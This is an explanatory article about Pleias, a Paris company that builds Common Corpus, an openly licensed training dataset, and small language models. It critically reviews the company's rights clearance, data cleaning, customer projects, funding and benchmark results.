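# Pleias: Pierre-Carl Langlais and small language models trained on open data

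## What is Pleias, who leads it and who supports it?

Pleias is a Paris company that assembles text for training artificial intelligence and builds small language models, programs that read and write text. Pierre-Carl Langlais, Ivan Yamshchikov and Anastasia Stasenko founded it in 2024, according to AI World's *Scaling AI responsibly* (2025). Its best-known work is Common Corpus, a dataset of about two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) collected from works that are free of copyright or that anyone may reuse. Most developers train on text copied from the web, largely without checking who holds the rights, and Pleias set out to show that developers don't need that text.

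### Pretraining and the source of the text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. Error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.61 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Pretraining reduces the average error over billions or trillions of tokens. Because the correct next token is already in the text, nobody has to label anything by hand, and developers can use as much text as they can find.

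The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The Pleias models that generate text have from about 57 million to 3 billion parameters, small enough for modest hardware. Small models can still be trained on enormous amounts of text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 300 billion tokens. It puts that of the smallest Qwen 3 model, a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 36 trillion, eighteen times the size of the Common Corpus dataset.

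The source of the training text matters because a model can learn only the languages, subjects and styles the text contains. It also matters to anyone who wants to share the work or check it. Langlais and colleagues describe how Books3, a collection of books used to train many models, was removed after a takedown request, and how the Dutch model GEITje was taken offline after complaints about its training text. Once such material is gone, other researchers can no longer repeat the experiments that relied on it.

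Pleias uses "open data" to mean data that anyone can obtain and that is either in the public domain or under an open licence. A work is in the public domain if its copyright has expired or never existed. An open licence is a standing permission from the rights holder to copy, change and republish a work, sometimes on conditions. For example, CC BY, a licence common in scientific publishing, requires reusers to name the author. A news article on a free website is usually neither in the public domain nor under an open licence, so being free to read online does not make a text open data. Training data is copyright-clean if it consists entirely of open data.

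### The founders

Langlais runs the technical side. GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile operators, listed him as co-founder and Chief Technology Officer when it announced a joint release with Pleias in April 2026. He came to language models from digital humanities and open science. Mozilla Builders' *Pleias* mentions a doctorate in information and communication from the Sorbonne and an earlier post as head of research at the company opsci. He writes on X as Alexander Doria, a name the press sometimes uses too. Under that name, he told VentureBeat in 2025 that small models had a commercial case because most private organisations in Europe had few graphics processors, yet data-protection law gave them strong reasons to run AI on their own machines.

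Stasenko is chief executive of Pleias and a senior associate lecturer in data analysis and digital strategy at Sorbonne-Nouvelle University. According to her speaker profile for the 2026 State of Open Con, a conference on open technology, she coordinated the creation of Common Corpus.

Yamshchikov is a professor at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt in Bavaria. He and Pavel Chizhov, the second author, both listed the university and Pleias as their affiliations on the Common Corpus paper. The university seems to be involved in the company's research, which may be why Stasenko's profile calls Pleias Franco-German. It is less clear whether Yamshchikov has a title at Pleias beyond co-founder.

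### From a public dataset to a data business

The first Common Corpus came out in March 2024. Pleias' *Releasing Common Corpus* reported that it contained 500 billion words, including 180 billion in English and 110 billion in French. Much of the text came from digitised newspapers and books. Pleias offered the dataset as evidence against large AI companies' claim that they could not train without copyrighted text.

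Pleias then released models on 5 December 2024. The programmer Willison (2024), in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*, listed three base models with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, and two versions for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search. In 2025 the company added Pleias-RAG, two models that quote their sources as they answer. In November 2025 it released Baguettotron, a model with 321 million parameters trained on SYNTH, the company's open dataset of synthetic data (text written by other language models). The April 2026 release with GSMA was CommonLingua, a model with 2 million parameters that identifies which of 334 languages a text is in, including 61 African languages. Langlais called it a first brick, arguing that nobody can curate text in a language they cannot identify.

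Pleias now offers customers mostly data products: Common Corpus, Synth and Stratum. Synth produces training data by simulating expert reasoning and a client's own procedures, including rare cases that real records seldom contain. Stratum turns a client's scattered documents into one structured collection for AI agents and filters out personal information before anything leaves the client's secure systems. The company still publishes language models and builds them for clients. Mozilla Builders had earlier introduced Pleias as a builder of "frontier AI" for document processing in regulated industries. The shift toward data makes commercial sense because a small company can hardly outspend the large laboratories on training, while companies that use those laboratories' models still need good data.

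### A model for the Paris metro

The clearest customer project is Sillon, a 600-million-parameter model that finds and interprets safety signals in messages from passengers of RATP, the Paris transport operator. Pleias says the model took three months to develop and is in production on RATP's infrastructure at the French cloud company Scaleway.

*Model in Distress* (2026), a paper by researchers from Pleias, RATP and two universities, describes how they built a model of this size for the task. They had 30 million tweets about French public transport, but only a small share expressed distress and many could identify private people, so they generated synthetic tweets. Google's Gemini 3 Pro first annotated a seed set of 3,000 tweets with labels for distress, tone and context and a written chain of reasoning. The team used these annotations to adapt four copies of Gemma, Google's downloadable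 model, some to annotate tweets and others to write a plausible tweet from an annotation. This produced 1,737,797 synthetic tweets. The team removed 14,429 that were too similar to real ones, then trained the small model on the rest and SYNTH.

For the test, nine to eleven people judged each of 2,000 real tweets, and the majority decided the label. In the results below, recall is the share of truly distressed messages that a model identifies.

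| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias model, reasoning in French | 600 million | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| CamemBERTv2, trained on the same synthetic tweets | 110 million | 79.3% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 3 Large | 675 billion | 78.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 72.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 71.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 67.5% | 36.8% |

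The accuracy lead over Mistral is about the size of the sampling error on 2,000 tweets, so the two are close to tied on that measure. The gap in recall is much larger, and recall probably matters more to an operator that might have to evacuate a stalled train. Pleias also states on its website that Sillon beats closed models 200 times its size. That ratio is hard to check because neither Anthropic nor Google discloses its models' sizes.

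CamemBERTv2, a simple French classifier less than a fifth as large, did as well once the team had trained it on the synthetic tweets. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the data. *Model in Distress* defends the larger model because it writes out its reasoning, which a member of staff can inspect and overrule. The project also depended on Gemini and Gemma, whose training data Google did not restrict to open works, so it is better evidence for synthetic data than for copyright-clean training.

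### An offline assistant for health workers

The second project is a medical assistant in West Africa. Pleias says it runs without internet on old Android phones, handles local languages and gives health workers quick guidance on treatment. The partner appears to be Kajou, a social business of the charity Libraries Without Borders. In April 2025, Pleias joined both organisations in a call for frugal, offline AI, which Bibliothèques Sans Frontières (2025) issued at a summit in Kigali. Pleias has also published a small model with "ksante" in its name, and kSANTÉ is Kajou's programme for community health workers.

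The programme puts 19 training modules and an AI assistant on a memory card that fits into a worker's phone. Kajou's *Discover our flagship programs* reports 5,000 users in Côte d'Ivoire, a rollout to 2,000 in Senegal and a 10% increase in knowledge after four months. Kajou (2025) had described the result in June 2025 as a gain of ten points on a test of basic knowledge, which is not necessarily a 10% increase.

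It is unclear how much of the measured gain is due to the assistant. Workers in Côte d'Ivoire had been using kSANTÉ since December 2024, but in January 2025 Kajou (2025) still described the chatbot as forthcoming, so some or all of the gain may predate it. The figure also covers the whole course, and separating the assistant's effect from that of the rest of the course would require comparing workers with and without the assistant.

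Pleias's models have at least one other humanitarian use. GENCI's *Pleias 1.0* (2025) reports that Pleias-RAG models run on Raspberry Pis, cheap computers the size of a bank card, as legal assistants for people who work with victims of sexual violence in Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### What Pleias contributed to Albert

Stasenko's profile at State of Open Con also states that Pleias "built Albert", the AI assistant for French civil servants, but DINUM, the state's digital agency, says in a press release that it developed Albert. AgentPublic, the state's page for sharing its models, likewise lists the two main Albert models as DINUM's, and names Langlais as one of two contacts for technical questions.

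Langlais therefore contributed to the work, but these records don't fully support the company's claim to have built Albert. The dates also cast doubt on that claim. Featherless AI's *AgentPublic/guillaumetell-7b* (2024) attributes the first of the models, Guillaume Tell, to Etalab, the state's open-data department, and dates it to 17 January 2024. If Pleias was founded that year, it was a few weeks old at most. Albert was also not a copyright-clean model. Its developers adapted existing models from Mistral and Meta, using several thousand examples of administrative questions and answers.

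The state has since moved towards Mistral, the largest French AI company. In an agreement published by the Ministère de l'Économie (2025), DINUM committed to providing an assistant based on Mistral's commercial Medium model by the end of 2025. A trial with 10,000 licences ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the government's public-service reform office. The site code.gouv.fr now lists the code of Albert's chat tool as archived, last changed in April 2026. DINUM still offers state employees Albert's programming interface.

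### Public support and private money

Public bodies have helped Pleias mainly with computing time and endorsement. LANGU:IA, a small French state team supported by the Ministry of Culture and DINUM, backed the first Common Corpus, though Pleias gave no figure for this support. The company has also linked this work to ALT-EDIC, a consortium of European states for language technology, but it is unclear what ALT-EDIC contributed.

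The most concrete help Pleias received was computing time on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. GENCI, the public agency that allocates this time, admitted Pleias to its Grand Challenge programme in 2024, and the company trained its Pleias 1.0 models on Jean Zay. A later grant of time on the machine supported the work on distress detection.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists Pleias among the projects in its Builders programme but gives no funding amount. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, publicised the expanded Common Corpus. Support from Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI launched at the 2025 Paris AI summit, is unconfirmed.

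Neither Pleias nor its backers appear to have published how much money the company has raised or how many people it employs. AI World mentions funding for synthetic data and specialised models but gives no figure. The Common Corpus paper gives a rough idea of the company's size. It has ten authors, all of whom worked at Pleias, though one had left by the time it appeared.

In June 2026 Langlais wrote on X that advocacy "doesn't pay compute or salary" and that research was facing cuts. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer replied that without advocacy there is no chance of funding. The company's history partly supports both views. Pleias received computing time on Jean Zay, and the public-interest case for open data plausibly helped to win it. Salaries are harder to fund. GENCI counted at least seven European language models that had used part of Common Corpus by September 2025, but the dataset is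 free, so this use brings in no licence fees.

Pleias continued its research after the posts. In July 2026, for the AI for Good summit in Geneva, it released models, datasets and software that run offline on hardware costing less than €100. As of December 2026, the company does not seem to have announced a new funding round or said how large the cuts were.

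## What is in Common Corpus, and how was it cleared and cleaned?

Common Corpus contains 1,998,647,168,282 tokens in about 517 million documents. Old books and newspapers make up 44% of it, and most of the rest is official records, scientific papers and computer code. Langlais and colleagues describe six collections in the final version of their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

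| Collection | Tokens | Main sources | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886.0 billion | Digitised books and newspapers from libraries and the Internet Archive | Expired copyright |
| Open Government | 407.1 billion | US patent office files, EU law, court decisions, financial filings | Described as public domain |
| Open Code | 283.2 billion | Software on GitHub | Permissive software licences |
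| Open Science | 281.2 billion | Papers found mainly through the OpenAlex catalogue | CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 or public domain |
| Open Web | 73.2 billion | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts | CC BY, CC BY-SA |
| Open Semantic | 68.0 billion | Wikidata, an open database of facts | CC0 |

English accounts for 48% of the tokens, French for 14% and German for 6%. Latin has 36 billion tokens, more than Italian, which reflects the influence of old libraries. Each document has fields for its licence, date, creator and language, so a developer can select, for example, only French texts from before 1900.

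### Why the totals differ

Pleias has changed the dataset several times. *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024) gave a total of 2,003,039,184,047 tokens for the November 2024 release, which had five collections and no Wikidata. Its web collection was larger than the current one (132 billion tokens, compared with 73 billion), and its science collection was smaller. By February 2025 the dataset's page showed the present total, which jmason.ie's *PleIAs/common_corpus* (2025) quotes. Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* reported that the dataset had grown to more than 2.267 trillion tokens, with major additions from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, India, Africa and South-East Asia. The 2026 paper still describes the smaller version.

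Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. In a test by Langlais and colleagues, Pleias's tokenizer averaged 2.44 tokens per Polish word and GPT-2's averaged 3.72. Small differences in token count between datasets therefore mean little unless both counts come from the same tokenizer.

### Clearing the rights

For old books and newspapers, the team generally relied on established libraries and archives to guarantee that a work was in the public domain. Where it couldn't, it applied its own rules:

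- For authors from outside the US, 70 years must have passed since the author's death. The team needed a name and a date of death for this, so it matched authors against a complete copy of Wikidata.
- For US authors, 95 years must have passed since publication.
- If the author was unknown, or the work was collective, as newspapers are, it must have appeared before 1884.

The team arrived at the 1884 limit by assuming that an author lived for another 70 years after publication, adding the 70 years of protection after death, and counting back those 140 years from 2024. (The appendix that lists the rules has "after 1884", evidently a slip, since the descriptions of individual datasets have "prior to 1884".) The team also assumed that scanning an old work creates no new rights, citing Article 14 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive.

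These rules are mostly cautious. For example, the team didn't try to add US works whose owners had failed to renew their copyright, because it lacked the legal expertise. Some source collections are harder to reconcile with the rules. The US newspapers run to 1963 and the European ones to 1990, but a 1963 newspaper is neither 95 years old nor from before 1884. If newspapers that recent remained after filtering, their copyright status must depend on the libraries' guarantees.

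For scientific papers, Pleias used OpenAlex, an open catalogue that records each paper's licence. Pleias kept papers that were under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, or in the public domain. CC BY-SA requires people who share an adapted version to use the same licence, and CC0 waives all rights. The selected papers contain 191.6 billion tokens, about two thirds of Open Science.

The code comes from The Stack, a large collection of software copied from GitHub. Pleias kept files under permissive licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD, which allow almost any reuse as long as the copyright notice stays in place. It also removed files that were mostly data. The YouTube transcripts come from 2,063,066 videos that their uploaders had published under CC BY.

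### Where a licence label can be wrong

The reliability of a licence label depends on the person or software that attached it. Langlais and colleagues explain that a Creative Commons logo on an ordinary web page may cover only part of the content. A blog's home page can show many articles under different licences, and a single page can contain photos that each have their own. Several earlier projects tried to find openly licensed pages in web archives, and all struggled with this problem. Pleias has therefore left general web archives out for now. It hopes to add them later by choosing sites carefully and using a language model to examine the pages in more detail.

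The same doubt applies to some sources that Pleias did include. Someone can upload a video under CC BY without owning the music or film clips in it, and a catalogue can record the wrong licence for a paper. According to The Decoder, Common Pile, a similar English dataset, leaves out OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, Pleias's collection of transcripts, over concerns that their licensing was unclear. OpenAlex alone supplies almost 10% of Common Corpus.

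Open Government includes annual reports that companies wrote and filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. A regulator's decision to publish a text doesn't by itself end the author's copyright. The licence counts also don't quite fit the description of the collections. Open Culture and Open Government together have 1.293 trillion tokens, but only 1.139 trillion tokens in the whole dataset have the label "Public Domain", so at least 150 billion tokens from these two collections must have another label or none.

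The ten most common labels cover 1.75 trillion tokens. The tenth covers only 1.88 billion, so either the remaining 248 billion tokens are spread across well over a hundred rarer labels, or some have no label. This doesn't show that the remaining texts are under copyright, but a cautious developer would want to check them before use.

### One newspaper page through the cleaning tools

When a library scans a French newspaper page from the 1870s, optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of print into text, may misread letters and run the columns together. Pleias built a set of tools for such pages. It used a different combination for each part of the dataset, according to the AI Alliance, so not every page went through all the steps below.

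The first tool, Segmentext, divides the page into parts and labels them as titles, body text, tables, authors, dates and so on. It uses only the text, because the layout is often lost by this stage. The team trained it on 3,500 hand-annotated documents.

Next, OCRoscope estimates how badly the OCR software misread the page. It first detects the language of the whole text, which is easy even when many words are garbled. It then runs the same detection on every sequence of seven words. These sequences are so short that a few misread letters are enough to make detection fail. The quality score is the share of sequences identified as being in the same language as the whole text.

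Langlais and colleagues give an example from the *Mercure Français* of 25 January 1793. The detector identified the whole text as French with more than 99% confidence, but it failed on 41% of the sequences, for a score of 59%. The French National Library's own estimate was 85% correct words. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that libraries' estimates can be too high.

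A slower and more accurate model, OCRerrcr, marks individual words that look wrong, such as "irom" in "passed irom her presence". It has 400 million parameters, and the team trained it on about 1,000 documents with hand-marked errors.

OCRonos then corrects the text. The team built it by training Meta's Llama 3 8B on badly digitised documents. In one example, it turned "aspart of aloan protect ion insurance policy" into "as part of a loan protection insurance policy". It usually leaves correct words alone, but it sometimes repeats words, and on a badly damaged page it may write plausible new text instead of recovering the original. According to the 2024 announcement, a much smaller model, OCRonos-Vintage, with 124 million parameters, corrected the historical texts, so it is unclear how much of the dataset each model corrected. The paper gives no error rate for the corrected text.

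The page may also contain racist or violent passages. Celadon, a classifier with about 140 million parameters, rates text on five kinds of harm: prejudice about race or origin, about gender or sexuality, about religion, about disability, and violence or abuse. Stasenko explained in *announcing common corpus* that the pipeline then removes harmful text or rewrites it synthetically.

The team used a small set of human ratings to adjust the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Celadon on 600,000 passages that Llama had rated from 0 to 3. Celadon performs about as well as Llama and rates 100,000 passages in five minutes instead of 3.4 hours. It has probably learned some of Llama's mistakes from the training ratings.

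The last step detects personal data and replaces it with realistic invented values, so a model can still learn how a phone number fits into a sentence. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, looks for phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, IP addresses and web addresses. This matters mainly for modern government and scientific documents, since a page from the 1870s contains almost none of these. With the standard settings, Presidio recognised 55–60% of texts that contained phone numbers, because formats vary so much. Pleias raised this to 85% by adding its own search patterns.

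### How a Wikidata record becomes a sentence

Wikidata stores each fact as three linked codes. Q41309 stands for the composer Franz Liszt, P27 for "country of citizenship" and Q171150 for the Kingdom of Hungary. Pleias, working with Wikimedia Deutschland, replaced each code with its name and kept the order, which gives "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary." The conversion used no language model, so there was little risk of inventing facts, but the result isn't quite a grammatical sentence.

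The team then put all available translations of each entry one after another. The collection covers about 300 languages. Langlais and colleagues expect that seeing the same fact in several languages may help a model connect them, but they don't report an experiment that tests this.

### Comparison with other datasets

Common Corpus stands out for combining open licensing with many languages. KL3M, a collection of mostly US government text, also meets a strict licensing standard but covers only English. FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, is much larger but consists of web pages whose rights nobody has checked individually.

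| Dataset | Approximate size | Languages | Content and licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Many; nine with over 10 billion tokens each | Varied; public domain and open licences |
| Common Pile | 1 trillion tokens | English | Varied; public domain and open licences |
| KL3M | 1.2 trillion tokens | English | Administrative and legal; mostly US public domain |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | English | Web crawl; rights largely unchecked |

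Both Common Corpus and Common Pile have been called the largest dataset of their kind. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes Common Pile as 8 terabytes and the largest dataset of openly licensed text. The table's figure of 1 trillion tokens for Common Pile is an estimate by Langlais and colleagues. At a typical four bytes per token, 8 terabytes would be nearer 2 trillion, so the two datasets may be closer in size than they appear in the table, depending on how much text one filters out before counting.

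Common Pile follows the Open Definition 2.1, which is close to Pleias's definition of open data. The disagreement over OpenAlex and YouTube is about whether their license labels are reliable enough.

Common Corpus overlaps very little with FineWeb. Among FineWeb's 1,000 largest web domains, Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names also appeared in Common Corpus. Even when both datasets draw on the same site, they often contain different text. For a scientific paper, a web crawler typically saves the page with the abstract, while Pleias collected the full PDF. Developers who already use a web crawl could therefore add Common Corpus and get mostly new material.

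### The open data paradox

The small overlap also supports what the team calls the "open data paradox". Much openly licensed text is hardly visible online, even though anyone may reuse it, and even less of it reaches the usual training datasets. Libraries keep millions of scanned books and newspapers behind search forms or in bulk files that crawlers don't open. Governments and scientific archives publish long PDFs, which most crawlers skip. Wikidata is free for anyone to use, but its files are in a format meant for exchanging data between programs, so few developers had trained language models on it.

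Langlais and colleagues think Common Corpus is still far from covering all available open data. If they are right, open text is scarce partly because much of it hasn't been collected, and more work could make the supply considerably larger. But they don't estimate how much remains, and a lot of it may have the same weaknesses as the text they have already collected.

One weakness of the dataset is that its literature and news are largely old, because copyright keeps out most modern novels and journalism. These texts reflect the knowledge, vocabulary and prejudices of their time. A model can learn style from an 1880 newspaper, but it won't learn much about current medicine or everyday speech. Some scans are also too poor to correct. Langlais and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors might help models cope with typos, which is possible but untested.

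Administrative text is more recent but repetitive. The US patent office alone supplies 200.5 billion tokens, about half of Open Government, and the team found less varied vocabulary in this collection than in the others. Scientific papers partly make up for this, but nearly 85% of them are in English. The dataset also has no examples of following instructions, which developers need to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The team acknowledges that two trillion tokens are enough only for small models.

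### Who has reused the dataset?

In *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn*, Langlais (2025) reported more than 700,000 downloads and named several well-known users. Downloads are a weak measure of use because one user can download a dataset many times and never train a model on it. Users' own papers are better evidence, but they support only part of his list.

*Under the Influence* (2026) studies influence functions, which estimate how much individual training texts affect a model's output. It uses Common Corpus because the researchers needed text they could legally share again. They first cleaned it further, removing documents in which less than 85% of the characters were letters or digits, or less than 85% were from the target language, partly to get rid of scanning errors. They also removed duplicates, although Pleias had described duplication as negligible. Sentences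 in their sample averaged 38.7 tokens, compared with 24.3 in Wikipedia.

Nvidia's use of Common Corpus is indirect. Langlais named Parakeet, the company's speech-recognition model. According to *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), 97% of the hours of speech-recognition training data came from Granary, a speech dataset in 25 European languages. *Granary* (2025) cites YouTube Commons, a small part of Common Corpus that Pleias also published separately. It is unclear how many of Granary's hours came from YouTube Commons.

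The claim about Anthropic is unconfirmed. The June 2025 abstract of the paper by Langlais and colleagues named Anthropic as a company already using the dataset, but the 2026 abstract omits this. Langlais's slides refer to "Circuit Transformers", apparently Anthropic's series of papers on how language models work internally. One paper in that series, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), took test passages from the non-book parts of the Pile, an older dataset. Another, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), describes its source only as "a text corpus of diverse prose", which could be Common Corpus. Even if it was, using the dataset to study an existing model wouldn't show that Anthropic trained Claude on it.

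Langlais also said that Pleias's cleaning software helped Harvard's data initiative and the training of Apertus, a Swiss open language model. This doesn't imply that either project used the text of Common Corpus.

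## How well do the small models work?

Pleias's models do well on a few narrow tasks, such as answering from supplied documents and recalling facts from the articles behind their training data. They are weaker at common-sense reasoning and general knowledge, and newer models have overtaken some of them. Pleias trained its first models on Common Corpus, then gave them exercises in reading documents, and later trained new models from scratch on synthetic exercises.

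### Pleias 1.0

The three base models of December 2024, with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, can only continue a text, not follow instructions. Langlais and colleagues trained the smallest on about one trillion tokens, a filtered part of Common Corpus. They trained the 1.2-billion model on the whole dataset once and the filtered part three times, about five trillion tokens in all. The two runs took 2,944 and 23,040 chip-hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. According to Pleias' *They Said It Couldn't Be Done*, training the largest model took 192 chips 20 days, or about 92,000 chip-hours. From the start, Pleias also supplemented the corpus with more than 30 billion words of synthetic text.

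Langlais and colleagues tested the two smaller models on three multilingual benchmarks. Every question has two options, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

- MultiBLiMP tests grammar. It pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical one that contains an error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.
- XStoryCloze gives a short story and asks which of two endings makes sense.
- XCOPA gives a statement and asks which of two events is its more likely cause or effect.

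| Model | Parameters | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 350M | 350 million | 0.774 | 0.509 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 0.762 | 0.533 | 0.544 |
| XGLM | 564 million | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | 0.683 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Pleias 1.2B | 1.2 billion | 0.797 | 0.526 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.799 | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| XGLM | 1.7 billion | 0.710 | 0.569 | 0.574 |
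| OLMo | 1 billion | 0.699 | 0.517 | 0.518 |

The paper concludes that the models perform "comparably" to others of their size. This is a fair, even modest, claim for grammar, since the 350-million-parameter model beats an XGLM model almost five times as large. The other two tests support it much less. All four of the smallest models score between 0.509 and 0.550 on those tests, and their scores are similar mainly because none of them can do the tasks well.

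The difference is clearer among the larger models. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, Pleias 1.2B gets about 5 on XStoryCloze and Gemma 3 1B gets about 19. Pleias beats OLMo on all three tests, but OLMo's training data is mostly English, which puts it at a disadvantage here. The paper includes no tests of these models on factual knowledge or mathematics.

Pleias considers the usual benchmarks unsuitable for small models and designed some of its own. In one, models had to continue texts in five European languages without switching to English. Pleias 350M, which has 350 million parameters, stayed in the right language 89.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for SmolLM, a similar-sized model from Hugging Face. In another, people rated responses to provocative prompts without knowing which model had written them. They judged 22.9% of Pleias 350M's responses toxic, compared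 with 37.4% of SmolLM's. That is a good result for a model trained on so many old books and newspapers, and suggests that the filtering helped.

### Why two trillion tokens is only enough for small models

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after their model. By this rule, two trillion tokens would suit a model with 100 billion parameters, so the limit to small models is surprising at first.

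The rule covers only the cost of training, though. A developer also pays for every answer the model gives, and larger models cost more to run, so it can make sense to train a small model on far more text than the rule prescribes. For Qwen 3 0.6B, the rule gives 12 billion tokens, but Alibaba used 36 trillion, 3,000 times as many, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Common Corpus would be enough for a model with only 33 million parameters.

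So the limit comes from competition more than from technology. Someone could train a 100-billion-parameter model on Common Corpus, but it would have to compete with models trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Repeating the text, as Pleias did for its 1.2-billion-parameter model, helps only up to a point.

Results from other teams suggest that training only on openly licensed text reduces performance little. The Common Pile team trained two English models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The team found both competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. But the Llama models date from 2023, and Comma's results don't directly measure the quality of Common Corpus. Salamandra and Apertus, two of the European models that GENCI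 counted as using the dataset, can't be used to isolate its effect either, because their developers mixed it with other text.

### Pleias-RAG and its quotations

A model with a few hundred million parameters can't store many facts, so Pleias-RAG, released in April 2025, relies on retrieved documents. Its two models are the 350-million-parameter and 1.2-billion-parameter base models, further trained to use those documents.

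Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* that the team had no large collection of real searches, so it simulated them. It picked a random excerpt from Common Corpus and used a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B to write a question that the excerpt could answer. It then ran a keyword search for related excerpts in a pool of 100,000. The result was a question with up to ten sources, like those a real search system might return.

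Gemma 3 27B wrote reasoning and answers for 4,000 of these examples. The team corrected this output and used it to train a smaller Gemma model, which processed the rest. The final collection had 3,126,691 examples with about 9.5 billion tokens, and the Pleias models were trained on almost two passes through it.

The team deliberately made some examples difficult. It shuffled the sources in half of them, because otherwise the answer was usually in the first source. In about 5% it swapped in an unrelated question, so the right response was to refuse. In another 10% it translated the question or some of the sources.

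Pleias-RAG writes its quotations itself, as part of the answer. For example, when asked for a tax office's opening hours, it gives the hours and then the sentence it took them from, inside a reference tag like those on Wikipedia. A reader can search the source for those exact words. The model can also shorten a long quotation to the relevant part. But it may misquote, or attach a correct quotation to a wrong answer.

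An example in the paper shows the second problem. A question in Italian asks who originally recorded the song that replaced "If You've Got Trouble" in the Beatles film *Help!* According to one source, Buck Owens first recorded the song, "Act Naturally". The 350-million model quotes this passage but names Lennon and McCartney as the original artist. Langlais and colleagues include the example to show the model's skill with languages, and note that two larger models failed on it. They don't mention that the answer is wrong, though a reader can tell from the quotation.

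The team's main tests were HotPotQA, with 7,405 questions, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with 12,557. Both require a model to combine facts from at least two of ten sources. The Pleias models scored highest of all the models tested on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotPotQA they beat the other models below 4 billion parameters and were about level with Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the team translated HotPotQA into French, German, Italian and Spanish, the Pleias models' scores stayed almost the same, while other models lost between 10% and 35% of theirs.

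These results are impressive for models this small, but Gemma 3 12B graded the answers. If it accepted mistakes like the one about "Act Naturally", some of the scores are too high. The tests also draw on Wikipedia, which supplied part of the training examples.

A later test by a competitor, occ-ai, was less favourable to Pleias-RAG. *OCC-RAG-1.7B* compares it with newer models on HotPotQA, on the harder MuSiQue, and on questions that the sources don't answer, which a model should refuse to answer.

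| Model | HotPotQA | MuSiQue | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias-RAG-1.2B | 48.5% | 15.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8% | 30.1% | 55.8% |
| OCC-RAG-0.6B | 57.6% | 36.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 60.9% | 30.7% | 82.8% |

MuSiQue normally comes with 20 sources, twice as many as Pleias-RAG had in training, which may explain part of that gap. The refusal result is harder to excuse, and it fits a weakness Langlais and colleagues had already reported. When they asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife was and the sources didn't mention her, the model summarised the chess player's life instead of saying it couldn't answer.

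OCC-RAG follows much the same recipe as Pleias-RAG, including separate sections for analysing the question and the sources, but occ-ai built its 1.7-billion-parameter model on Qwen 3, a stronger starting point. *OCC-RAG* (2026) concludes that small models can learn to stick to their sources with the right training. That supports Pleias's approach, even though occ-ai's models now do better.

### How SYNTH turns articles into exercises

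With SYNTH, released in November 2025, Langlais and his team stopped using ordinary text for pretraining. Pleias' *SYNTH* (2025) argues that the little written-out reasoning in web text tends to be isolated and noisy, so a small model has to read trillions of tokens before it picks up much of it. If developers generate text that shows the reasoning directly, the model should need far fewer tokens. They can also choose which facts the model will memorise.

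SYNTH starts from about 50,000 "vital articles", which Wikipedia's volunteers chose as the most important topics for an encyclopedia. To turn a paragraph about the Roman general Scipio Africanus into a question and answer, for example, software first picks random requirements for the question, such as its difficulty, its language and the kind of person asking. A model then writes a question that meets these requirements. A search adds the most similar paragraph from elsewhere in the collection, and a second model writes the reasoning and the answer.

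The second model is given the paragraph about Scipio but writes as if it had to work out the answer. Pleias calls this "backreasoning". The model in training gets only the question, the reasoning and the answer, so it is trained to reach the fact without the paragraph. The method requires few resources and keeps the answers close to the source. But because the reasoning is a reconstruction, it may look convincing even if it would not lead someone to the answer.

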